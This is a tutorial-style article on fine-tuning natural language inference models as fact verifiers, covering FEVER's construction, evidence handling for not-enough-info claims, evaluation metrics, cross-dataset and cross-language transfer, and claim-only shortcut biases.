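# Fine-tuning natural language inference models for fact verification, and how well they transfer

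## Claims, evidence and natural language inference

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a given text, the *evidence*, supports a statement, the *claim*. The answer, or *verdict*, is supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI), though some datasets omit NEI. A model that takes a claim and evidence and returns a verdict is a *verifier*. Researchers usually build one by taking a neural network that already performs a closely related task, natural language inference, and training it further on claims paired with evidence. The resulting model often does very well on new examples from the dataset it was trained on, but much worse on claims from elsewhere.

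Suppose the claim is "The library on Mill Street opens on Sundays." A notice that reads "Mill Street library: open daily, 9 to 5" supports it. A notice that reads "Mill Street library: Monday to Saturday only" refutes it. A notice about the library's new collection of board games neither supports nor refutes it, so the verdict is NEI, even if the reader knows that the library opens on Sundays.

The verdict describes how the claim relates to the given evidence. If the first notice is ten years old and the library has since closed, "supported" is still the right verdict for that pair. Thorne (2022) states explicitly in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* that the aim is to assess this relation, not to build a machine that tells truth from falsehood.

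### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognising textual entailment, has the same structure as fact verification. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, *contradiction* means that it must be false if the premise is true, and *neutral* covers everything else.

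Early NLI datasets were too small to train a neural network well. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford corpus (SNLI), which was large enough, with 570,152 pairs. They showed about 2,500 crowdworkers photo captions without the photos and asked them to write three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The crowdworkers therefore wrote each hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance.

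Captions also make it clearer whether two sentences are about the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Because each pair was based on a single photo, workers could assume that the two sentences described the same scene. Even so, annotators did not always agree on the label. When Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for each of 56,951 pairs, at least three of the five annotators agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%.

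Captions describe visible scenes, so they leave out beliefs, dates, possibilities and much else that claims are about. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI (MNLI) to fill this gap. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include government reports, travel guides, fiction and telephone calls. The labels are about as arguable as SNLI's. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the official label is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment.

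Only five of the ten genres appear in MNLI's training data. Half the test set comes from those five ("matched") and half from the others ("mismatched"), so it also tests transfer to new genres. Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, a recurrent network that was then close to the best on SNLI. Trained on MNLI, it scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half, so it was almost as accurate on new genres. On SNLI the same model scored 60.7%, 26 points below the 86.7% of a copy trained on SNLI, although the two corpora have the same three labels and were collected in nearly the same way.

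An NLI model can be used for fact verification by treating the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Entailment then becomes supported, contradiction becomes refuted, and neutral becomes NEI. Thorne uses this mapping but points out that the labels differ slightly in meaning. For entailment and contradiction, SNLI's annotators wrote sentences that were *definitely* true or false. In FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia that Thorne and colleagues built, the labels depend on what an average person would have reason to believe. For example, one FEVER claim says that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. A sentence that names Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer counts as refuting it, although a film can have two directors. Yet the FEVER guidelines treat a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer as insufficient to refute "Shakira is Canadian",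 because a person can hold two citizenships. The boundary between refuted and NEI is partly a matter of convention, and a model trained on one dataset learns that dataset's convention.

### How a pair classifier reaches a verdict

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern for most later verifiers. BERT is a transformer encoder, a network in which the representation of each word draws on all the other words in the input, before and after it. For a claim and its evidence, the steps are these:

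1. The software splits both texts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them in one sequence: a classification marker, the claim, a separator marker, the evidence.
2. Each token becomes a vector, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of the two texts it belongs to.
3. The vectors pass through the encoder's layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In every layer, attention mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "Sundays" in the claim can take in "Monday to Saturday only" from the evidence.
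4. The final vector at the classification marker, 1,024 numbers long in the larger BERT, stands for the whole pair. Multiplying it by a small matrix with one row per verdict gives three scores.
5. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

*Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023) used the same layout with RoBERTa-large, a later variant of BERT with 355 million parameters.

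Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model is. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict. Suppose the three scores come out as 2.0 for supported, 0.5 for NEI and −1.0 for refuted:

| Verdict | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Loss if this verdict is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
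| Supported | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NEI | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| Refuted | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

(The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) If the annotators marked the claim as supported, the loss is small and training changes little, but if they marked it as refuted, the loss is 3.24 and the correction is large. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the model's probability for that verdict, with 1 subtracted for the correct verdict. When refuted is correct, the slopes are −0.96 for refuted, 0.79 for supported and 0.18 for NEI. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, so the refuted score goes up and the other two go down.

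The loss depends only on the final probabilities, not on how the model arrives at them. If certain words in claims tend to occur with certain verdicts, a model can lower its loss by relying on those words and ignoring the evidence. To measure how accurately a model can predict verdicts this way, researchers train a claim-only baseline, a model that receives no evidence.

### What fine-tuning changes

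The encoder is pre-trained before fine-tuning. BERT's pre-training consisted mainly of predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning adds only the matrix that produces the scores, which has 3 rows of 1,024 numbers, compared with 340 million parameters in the larger BERT. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, old and new, by a small step after each batch of examples. Devlin and colleagues needed only three passes over the training data, and the larger BERT reached 86.7% on the matched half of MNLI. The larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran several random restarts and kept the best. A verifier that begins as an NLI model is fine-tuned twice, first on SNLI or MNLI and then on claims with evidence. It can keep its three outputs because the NLI labels correspond to the verification labels.

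Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), reduced the number of weights to train by freezing the pre-trained weights and training small added matrices beside them. The original layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, and the adapted layer multiplies it by *W* + *BA*. *B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and the narrow dimension *r* (the rank) is typically small, such as 8. For a *W* of 1,024 by 1,024, full fine-tuning adjusts 1,048,576 numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the pre-trained model. After training, *BA* can be added into *W*, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

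On MNLI, RoBERTa-large with LoRA scored 90.6% with 0.8 million trained parameters, against 90.2% for full fine-tuning of all 355 million. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Hu and colleagues took the second from earlier work and did not run both methods under the same conditions. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared the methods more carefully in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, using models of 400 million parameters to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. At conventional learning rates (the rate sets the size of each training step), full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points. On the encoder, that lead disappeared when the researchers searched for both methods' learning rates in the same way. A two-point gap between two verifiers may therefore come from how their learning rates were chosen.

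Forgetting could matter more for transfer than a point or two of accuracy. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the smaller BERT on several language tasks in a row and measured how much performance it lost on the earlier ones. The average loss was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the LoRA models had lower average accuracy at the end, 59.5% against 64.5%, so they had probably learned less in the first place.

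### Finding the evidence first

Outside a dataset, a fact-checking system has to find the evidence for a claim itself, so a full system works in two stages. A retriever searches a collection such as Wikipedia for promising documents and then, in many systems, for the best sentences inside them. A verifier then returns a verdict based on the retrieved text. If the retriever misses the decisive sentence, even a perfect verifier should return NEI, and that answer will be marked wrong against the dataset's label.

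For this reason, most studies of verifiers use *gold evidence*, which annotators chose, instead of *retrieved evidence*, which a search component found. A wrong verdict then points to the verifier or a bad label, since the search can't have failed. Thorne trained a RoBERTa verifier that was right on 88.5% of FEVER development claims with gold evidence, but only 65.6% with retrieved evidence. Training the verifier on retrieved evidence raised its accuracy on retrieved evidence to 77.2%, which suggests that part of the gap came from training on clean evidence and testing on noisy search results.

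Newer models still have this problem. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested two sizes of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, on four datasets and found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Poor evidence can even be worse than none. On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about the climate, the smaller Llama was right 52.6% of the time when given only the claim, and 28.2% when also given retrieved scientific abstracts.

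NEI claims have no gold evidence, more or less by definition, so researchers must supply other text. When Thorne paired these claims with random sentences from Wikipedia, a verifier recognised 99% of them, presumably because an unrelated sentence gives the answer away. With sentences from pages that a retriever had found for the claim, the figure fell to 79%. For the RoBERTa verifier, switching from random to retrieved sentences lowered overall accuracy from 94.9% to 88.5%.

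### Measuring a verifier

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. It is easy to interpret, but it overrates a model that favours the most common label. Two other measures correct for this by giving each label equal weight. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recalls for all the labels. The *recall* for "refuted", for example, is the share of truly refuted claims that the verifier marks as refuted. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, where each F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The *precision* for "refuted" is the share of the verifier's "refuted" verdicts that are correct.

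Consider a verifier that ignores its input and always answers "supported". According to Pan and colleagues, 52% of FEVER's claims are supported, 22% refuted and 26% NEI. On a test set with that mix:

- Accuracy is 52%.
- Balanced accuracy is 33%, the average of recalls of 100%, 0% and 0%.
- Macro-F1 is about 0.23. For "supported", precision is 0.52 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1.04 / 1.52, or 0.68. The other two labels score 0, and a third of 0.68 is 0.23.

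On a two-label dataset with an even split, the same useless verifier gets 50% accuracy, 50% balanced accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.33. Two-label and three-label tests therefore have different baselines, so comparing their scores directly is a mistake.

Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of labels, which matters when a verifier moves between datasets. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy (under the name macro recall) stays the same when only the label mix changes, but macro-F1 does not, because precision depends on how common each label is. For example, a verifier that is right on 80% of supported claims and 80% of refuted ones has a macro-F1 of 0.80 when there are equal numbers of each, but 0.66 when there are 90 supported claims for every 10 refuted. Opitz also warns that some papers use "macro-F1" for a different formula, which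 averages precision and recall over the labels before combining them, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

The standard way to test transfer is to train a verifier on one dataset and score it on another. This is *zero-shot transfer* if the verifier was trained on no examples from the second dataset, and *few-shot transfer* if it was further trained on a small number of them. The natural comparison for both is the in-domain score, which comes from a model trained on the target dataset. In papers on large language models, "zero-shot" can also mean that a model works from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning for the task, which is how Usmanova and colleagues use it for Llama.

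## Adapting a general inference model to FEVER

In 2017, fifty teams entered the Fake News Challenge, a competition in matching claims to news articles. Its dataset contained 300 claims, far too few to train a neural verifier. *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), supplied 185,445 claims, each checked against Wikipedia.

### How annotators made the claims

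The team took the introductions from the June 2017 versions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator saw one randomly chosen sentence and wrote claims based on it, each stating a single fact about the page's subject. Claims that only rephrased the sentence would have been too easy to check, and claims from the annotator's own knowledge might have been impossible to check against Wikipedia. The team therefore also showed the annotator the opening sentence of every page linked from the source sentence, and allowed claims to use those facts.

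Annotators then wrote six kinds of *mutations*, or altered versions of their claims. They paraphrased the claim, negated it, replaced something in it with a similar or a dissimilar thing, or made it more specific or more general. For example, if the claim was "The library on Mill Street opens on Sundays", a replacement might give "opens on Saturdays", and a more specific version might give "opens at nine on Sundays". A mutation can leave a true claim true, make it false, or make it impossible to check. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the team changed the interface to flag that word. Some such habits remained, and models could later use them to guess many verdicts from a claim's wording.

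Annotators labelled the claims in a separate task. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence, and could choose evidence from that page, from pages it linked to, or from any other Wikipedia page. They labelled a claim as supported or refuted if the chosen sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve it, and as NEI if nothing in Wikipedia could settle the matter. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and 12% need sentences from more than one page. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous US county needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

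Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement for SNLI was 0.7, but its annotators had an easier task because the premise was already supplied. FEVER's evidence is less dependable than its labels because it is incomplete. When expert annotators searched Wikipedia without a time limit for 1% of the claims, they showed that the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the usable sentences.

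| Split | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 (55%) | 29,775 (20%) | 35,639 (25%) |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for a competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

Most claims in the training data are labeled "supported", but the other splits are balanced, so a verifier that always answers "supported" scores 33% on them. Thorne and colleagues put all claims from the same source page in the same split.

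### From claims to NLI pairs

In the original task, a system receives only the claim and must find the evidence itself. The competition's main measure, the FEVER score, counts a supported or refuted verdict as correct only if the system also returns a complete set of evidence sentences. Thorne and colleagues' own system got 50.9% of test labels right, but only 31.9% when it also had to produce the evidence.

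An inference model needs pairs of texts. The NLI version of FEVER comes from the work of Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018), whose paper *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* described the system that won the competition. To make each pair, they joined all the evidence sentences for a claim into one premise and used the claim as the hypothesis. They then replaced each verdict with the corresponding NLI label.

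A widely available copy of these pairs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, reverses the columns, putting the claim under "premise" and the evidence under "hypothesis". The order matters because inference runs in one direction. If a library opens daily, it must open on Sundays, but opening on Sundays doesn't mean it opens daily. A model can be fine-tuned on either order, as long as users then keep to it. One model trained on this copy, Hugging Face's *fever-nli-modernbert-large*, takes the claim first, so anyone who puts the evidence first, as in SNLI, is using an order the model was not trained on.

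### Text for claims that have no evidence

Not Enough Info (NEI) claims, about a quarter of the training data, come without evidence, and the text that researchers pair with them affects what the model learns.

NEI claims paired with random Wikipedia sentences are very easy to recognise, as Thorne's 99% result showed. A model trained on these pairs can lower its loss by checking whether the two texts share a topic, answering NEI if they don't and choosing between supported and refuted if they do. It never has to learn that a notice about the Mill Street library's board games doesn't show whether the library opens on Sundays. In practice, a retriever nearly always returns text on the right topic, so such a model will hardly ever answer NEI.

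Thorne and colleagues saw this happen. They trained a decomposable attention model, a small inference network that predates BERT, in two ways. One version got random sentences for its NEI claims, and the other got sentences from the page that a search ranked closest to the claim. They then tested both versions on the development set, first with gold evidence and then with retrieved evidence:

| Text for NEI claims in training | Gold evidence | Retrieved evidence, verdict only | Retrieved evidence, verdict and evidence both correct |
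|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.0% | 50.4% | 23.5% |
| Sentence from the nearest page | 80.8% | 52.1% | 32.6% |

With gold evidence, the version trained on random sentences scores 7 points higher, but the test was presumably easier for it. NEI claims in the development set, like those in training, have no evidence, so their text presumably came from the same kind of sampling. With retrieved evidence, the ranking reverses. The version trained on random sentences often called a claim supported or refuted when the text was merely on the same topic. The gap is much wider in the last column, probably because a correct NEI verdict counts without any evidence. A model that rarely answers NEI loses those points, and many of its correct supported and refuted verdicts don't count because they lack the required evidence.

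The method used to choose on-topic text also matters. Nie and colleagues drew three to five sentences for each NEI claim from the output of their own sentence selector, a neural network trained to find evidence. When they instead used TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones, the F1 score for NEI fell from 63.3 to 56.3 and the FEVER score fell from 66.1 to 62.5. Both methods produce related sentences, but at test time the verifier receives those from the neural selector, which are harder to tell apart from real evidence. It seems safest to train on the output of the retriever that the finished system will use.

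A better retriever, however, is more likely to find a sentence that does settle a claim marked NEI, which gives the pair the wrong label. This is probably uncommon, since Thorne and colleagues found only 4 wrong labels when they checked 227 examples by hand.

### What training on FEVER adds

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, measured how much a general inference model gains from FEVER. They trained two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that shares weights between layers, on MNLI, on FEVER and on both. They tested with gold evidence, and gave each NEI claim a random sentence from the article that a keyword search ranked first. Accuracy on FEVER was:

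| Training data | ALBERT-base | ALBERT-xlarge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 65.70% | 70.47% |
| FEVER only | 95.07% | 96.47% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.62% | 96.81% |

Training on FEVER removes nearly nine-tenths of the larger model's errors. Once there are over 100,000 FEVER examples to train on, adding general inference data from MNLI raises the FEVER score by only a third of a point. Training on FEVER also narrows the larger model's lead over the smaller one from almost 5 points to 1.4.

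A model that scores 88.91% on MNLI gets nearly 30% of FEVER wrong. Schuster and colleagues don't break down the errors, but FEVER's examples suggest some reasons. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) includes the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books", which FEVER labels as refuted by a sentence saying that she appears in American ones. A character could appear in both, so a strict NLI model might well predict neutral. Yet the guidelines treat "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI when the evidence says she is Colombian, and a model would probably need FEVER examples to learn this difference. Another claim says that Roman Atwood is a content creator, and its evidence sentence begins "He is best known for his vlogs". The sentence supports the claim only if "he" is Atwood, which an annotator could tell from the page title.

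So part of the 26-point gain comes from learning FEVER's conventions, and part from learning its shortcuts. The FEVER score doesn't show how much, if any, comes from a better ability to compare a claim with evidence. Transfer in the other direction is poor. ALBERT-xlarge trained only on FEVER was right on just 38% of MNLI, where random guessing would get about 33%. Training on FEVER's short factual claims apparently does little to improve inference on fiction or telephone calls, although the two datasets' labels correspond. MNLI, which covers ten genres, transfers much better to FEVER.

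SNLI transfers worse than MNLI. Thorne and colleagues tested a decomposable attention model trained only on SNLI. Given gold evidence, it classified 38.5% of FEVER's development claims correctly, less than half the score of the same network trained on FEVER.

Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper (2021), in *WikiCheck*, got an even lower figure with newer encoders. They wanted their free fact-checking service, built on Wikipedia's search, to run on cheap machines. Their network therefore encodes the claim and the evidence separately and compares the two vectors only at the end, so it can store and reuse them. Versions trained on SNLI scored about 85% on SNLI but never more than 30% on FEVER.

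The transfer test on FEVER dropped NEI claims and used only two labels, so random guessing would score 50%, far better than the model's 30%. Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper don't explain the low score. A likely reason is that a model trained on SNLI still has three outputs, and "neutral" is always wrong on a test set with no neutral examples. If so, much of the failure comes from the model predicting "neutral", and less from an inability to tell support from refutation.

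Their next experiment fits this explanation, up to a point. They kept the encoder that they had trained on SNLI, froze it, and retrained only the last layer on FEVER, still with two labels:

| Encoder | Last layer retrained | All layers trained on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 70.1% | 79.8% |
| BART-base | 74.4% | 85.2% |

Retraining one layer takes the models from under 30% to over 70%, so the SNLI encoders already carried useful information about FEVER pairs. The remaining 10 or 11 points required changes to the encoder. The gap may be smaller for a standard pair classifier, where attention can compare the words of the claim and the evidence in every layer. In WikiCheck's network, the last layer has to make the whole comparison from separate summaries of the two.

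WikiCheck's final models use three labels, with sampled text for NEI claims. Adding the third label makes the task much harder. BART-base got 85% of supported and refuted claims right when those were the only options, but about 68% when it could also answer NEI. Most of the difficulty came from refuted claims. The researchers found that some evidence sentences recurred many times in the training data, mostly with the same verdict, so a model could memorise the sentence. They removed duplicates, balanced the labels for these sentences and discarded some of the NEI examples, which shrank the training set by 28%. Training on the smaller set raised the final model's accuracy from 74.8% to 75.9% overall, and from 68.3% to 71.9% on supported and refuted claims.

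### The mixed recipe and Adversarial NLI

Many people who need a verifier download a model already trained on several inference datasets at once, usually SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), instead of training one on FEVER alone.

ANLI was an attempt to collect examples that existing models could not solve. As Schuster and colleagues describe it, the work went in three rounds:

1. The researchers trained a model on the inference data they had.
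2. Crowdworkers wrote inputs designed to make that model fail.
3. The researchers trained a new model and the crowdworkers started again, now with a different opponent.

When a crowdworker for ANLI spots a shortcut that the current model uses, they can write examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Ordinary datasets lack this process, so a shortcut that works on most examples remains useful however many are added. However, ANLI's examples reflect the weaknesses of particular models, which later models may not share.

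ANLI's examples were hard for models that had not trained on them. ALBERT-xlarge scored 36.4% on ANLI after training on MNLI, 36.0% after FEVER and 37.7% after both, all close to the one-third expected from guessing. The same ALBERT models scored 89% on MNLI and 96% on FEVER. The low ANLI scores are partly by design, because crowdworkers wrote the examples to fool models trained on MNLI and FEVER.

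It is less clear whether adding ANLI, a dataset built to expose models' weaknesses, makes a FEVER verifier more robust. Schuster and colleagues tried it with ALBERT-xlarge, and the gains were modest. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 73% on claims that competitors had written to defeat FEVER-trained models, and from 87% to 91% on claim-evidence pairs rewritten so that a claim's wording no longer gave away the verdict.

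The best-known mixed model, Hugging Face's *roberta-large-snli_mnli_fever_anli_R1_R2_R3-nli*, is RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. Its files date from 2020 and 2021. PromptLayer's *DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli* describes a later model that drops SNLI and adds two newer inference datasets, LingNLI and WANLI, for a total of 885,242 pairs. It has 435 million parameters and gets 91.2% on the matched half of MNLI. Researchers have also used mixed NLI training as a starting point for new verification datasets. The baseline verifier in *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER with evidence from tables as well as sentences, is a RoBERTa classifier first trained on several NLI datasets.

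These names matter when reading transfer results, because a model trained on FEVER has already learned the dataset's conventions. Its FEVER score is an in-domain score, even if the person running the test did no further training. If the model does well on a different dataset of claims about Wikipedia, it is also hard to tell how much of its success comes from general inference and how much from FEVER.

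### An NLI classifier as an outside verifier

Large language models can now read evidence and give a verdict themselves, but some systems still use a small NLI classifier to check their work. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, built one around Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on VitaminC, another set of Wikipedia claims. For each claim, the system works as follows:

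1. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia.
2. The language model writes 16 candidate answers, each based on a random selection of those passages. An answer contains a verdict of true, false or uncertain, a reason and citations.
3. A separate NLI classifier compares the claim with each passage and gives probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction.
4. A formula combines these probabilities with checks on the citations and on whether the classifier and the language model agree.
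5. A small statistical model turns the result into a confidence estimate. The system returns the candidate with the highest confidence, or "uncertain" if its scores are too low.

The full system got 84.7% of FEVER verdicts right. Without the classifier's help in choosing a candidate, it got 76.2%. These scores are not comparable with ALBERT's 96%, because R2VC has to find its own evidence.

The classifier had never been trained on FEVER. Its description page, Hugging Face's *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference*, lists SNLI and MNLI as its training data and reports scores of 92.2% on SNLI and 90.5% on the mismatched half of MNLI. So an unadapted general inference model appears to add 8 points to a system whose language model was trained for fact-checking. Helping to choose among 16 answers may be easier than giving verdicts alone, which would explain how such a classifier can be useful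 here even though ALBERT-xlarge reached only 70% when trained on MNLI alone.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. Dixit and Pandey list an "NLI-only baseline", which ought to show how the classifier performs alone, but its figures are identical to those of the bare language model on every measure. The printed formula is also puzzling because it gives most of its weight to entailment and subtracts points for contradiction, whichever verdict the candidate proposes. As printed, it would score a clearly refuted claim far below the threshold and return "uncertain". That would make 84.7% accuracy hard to reach, so the code probably differs from the formula. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 errors by hand and found that the most common cause was failed retrieval, often because the system had found a page about the wrong person or thing. When the classifier was at fault, it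 had often confused entailment with contradiction.

### FEVER in other languages

All the models so far worked in English. Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *XFEVER*, tested whether English training carries over to other languages. They used the translation service DeepL to put FEVER's claims and evidence into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, keeping only claims that a single sentence can settle. They assumed that a correct translation leaves the verdict unchanged. They then trained verifiers on the English pairs alone and tested them in all six languages:

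| Language | RoBERTa-large | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| Spanish | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| French | 72.2% | 85.3% |
| Indonesian | 54.3% | 85.5% |
| Japanese | 39.0% | 82.0% |
| Chinese | 37.5% | 83.1% |

RoBERTa was pre-trained on English and did little better than guessing in Japanese and Chinese. XLM-R, pre-trained on text in 100 languages, lost between 2 and 8 points. Whether FEVER training helps in another language therefore depends on the encoder's pre-training data. The verifier's confidence transferred less well than its accuracy. The average gap between XLM-R's confidence and its accuracy grew from 9 percentage points in English to 15 in Japanese.

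Adding the machine-translated pairs to the training data closed most of the gap in accuracy. XLM-R then scored between 88.0% and 88.7% in the five other languages, and 89.7% in English. Machine translation does not seem to have distorted the results much, because average accuracy differed by less than a point on 600 examples that professional translators had also translated.

This test changes only the language. The claims have the same subjects, six kinds of mutation and labelling conventions as in English, and some of the wording that reveals the verdict probably survives translation. A model could therefore perform only slightly worse in Spanish than in English, yet much worse on English claims that people made for their own reasons.

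## How FEVER-trained models guess verdicts without reading the evidence

Random guessing scores 33% on FEVER's balanced development set. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to give verdicts from the claims alone, and it scored 61.7%. The original FEVER system, which searched Wikipedia for evidence, scored 52.1%. The competition's winning system, by Nie and colleagues, scored only 8 points higher than the claim-only BERT.

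Those two systems had to find their own evidence, so the comparison makes evidence look less useful than it is. Thorne later trained RoBERTa with and without evidence, using gold evidence where it existed:

| Labels | Guessing | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, refuted, NEI | 33% | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| Supported, refuted | 50% | 79.1% | 92.2% |

With three labels, seeing the evidence raises a FEVER-trained verifier's score by 27 points, so the model clearly uses it. With two labels, the gain is only 13 points, so a high score on two-label FEVER is a weak sign that a model compares the claim with the evidence.

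A claim-only model could be relying on wording or on facts from BERT's pre-training, which included Wikipedia. To separate the two, Schuster and colleagues trained an older sentence encoder, InferSent, on the claims. It scored 57.3% when it started from pre-trained word vectors and 54.1% when it started from random ones, which contain no information about the world. Most of the score therefore seems to come from patterns in FEVER's claims.

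Real-world claims can have such patterns too. On two collections of them, LIAR-Plus and MultiFC, Thorne's RoBERTa model did slightly better without the accompanying text than with it, though that text is not always evidence for the verdict. Thorne attributes the patterns to political viewpoints and to fact-checkers' choices about what to check. FEVER's patterns come from how its annotators altered sentences, so they are unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

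### The phrases that give verdicts away

To find the wording responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked the *bigrams* (pairs of neighbouring words) in the training claims by how strongly each goes with a verdict. The simplest measure would be the share of a bigram's occurrences that fall in, say, refuted claims. But a bigram that occurs only once always has a share of 100% for some verdict, so rare phrases would fill the top of the list. They used *local mutual information* (LMI), which also takes account of how common the phrase is. For a phrase *w* and a verdict *l*:

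LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is the share of all bigrams that are *w* in a claim with verdict *l*, *p*(*l* | *w*) is the share of *w*'s occurrences that are in claims with verdict *l*, and *p*(*l*) is the share of all bigrams that are in claims with verdict *l*.

Suppose the training claims contain a million bigrams, 20% of them in refuted claims. "Did not" occurs 1,250 times, and 83% of those occurrences (1,038) are in refuted claims. Then *p*(*w*, *l*) is 0.001038, the natural logarithm of 0.83 / 0.20 is 1.42, and the LMI is 0.00148. The 83% is FEVER's real figure, and the other inputs are round numbers that reproduce the LMI in the paper. A phrase that occurs five times, always in refuted claims, has a far lower LMI of 0.000005 × 1.61, or 0.000008.

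"Did not" tops the list for refuted claims. The table shows some of the highest-ranked phrases for each verdict, and how often that verdict is the right one:

| Phrase | Verdict | Training claims | Development claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | Refuted | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | Refuted | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | Refuted | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | Refuted | 88% | 96% |
| least one | Supported | 90% | 77% |
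| person who | Supported | 90% | 61% |
| worked with | NEI | 40% | 56% |

FEVER's claims start out as true statements from Wikipedia, so negating one usually makes it false. The annotation interface flagged the word "not", and some annotators may have switched to "failed to" or "refused to". These phrases are slightly better clues than "did not" that a claim is false. The clues for NEI (not enough info) are much weaker, and three of its top ten bigrams are people's names that never occur in the development claims.

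### The Symmetric test set

These counts show that a shortcut exists, but a verifier that also sees the evidence might not take it. To find out, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each of 239 pairs from FEVER. The new texts contradict the old ones, and all four combinations go into the test. For the library on Mill Street, they would look like this:

| | Evidence: "Open daily, 9 to 5" | Evidence: "Monday to Saturday only" |
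|---|---|---|
| **Claim: "The library opens on Sundays"** | Supported | Refuted |
| **Claim: "The library is closed on Sundays"** | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim occurs once with each verdict. A model that uses only the claim gives the same answer both times, so it is right once and scores 50%, whatever it has learned about wording. The same is true of a model that uses only the evidence or relies on memorized facts. In one example from the dataset, the new evidence states that Aristotle never visited Athens, so the verifier should mark "Aristotle did not visit Athens" as supported.

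The full set has 956 pairs. Two people labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended verdict in 94% of cases. Schuster and colleagues then compared three trained models on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims and on the newly written pairs:

| Model | FEVER | Newly written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' system | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

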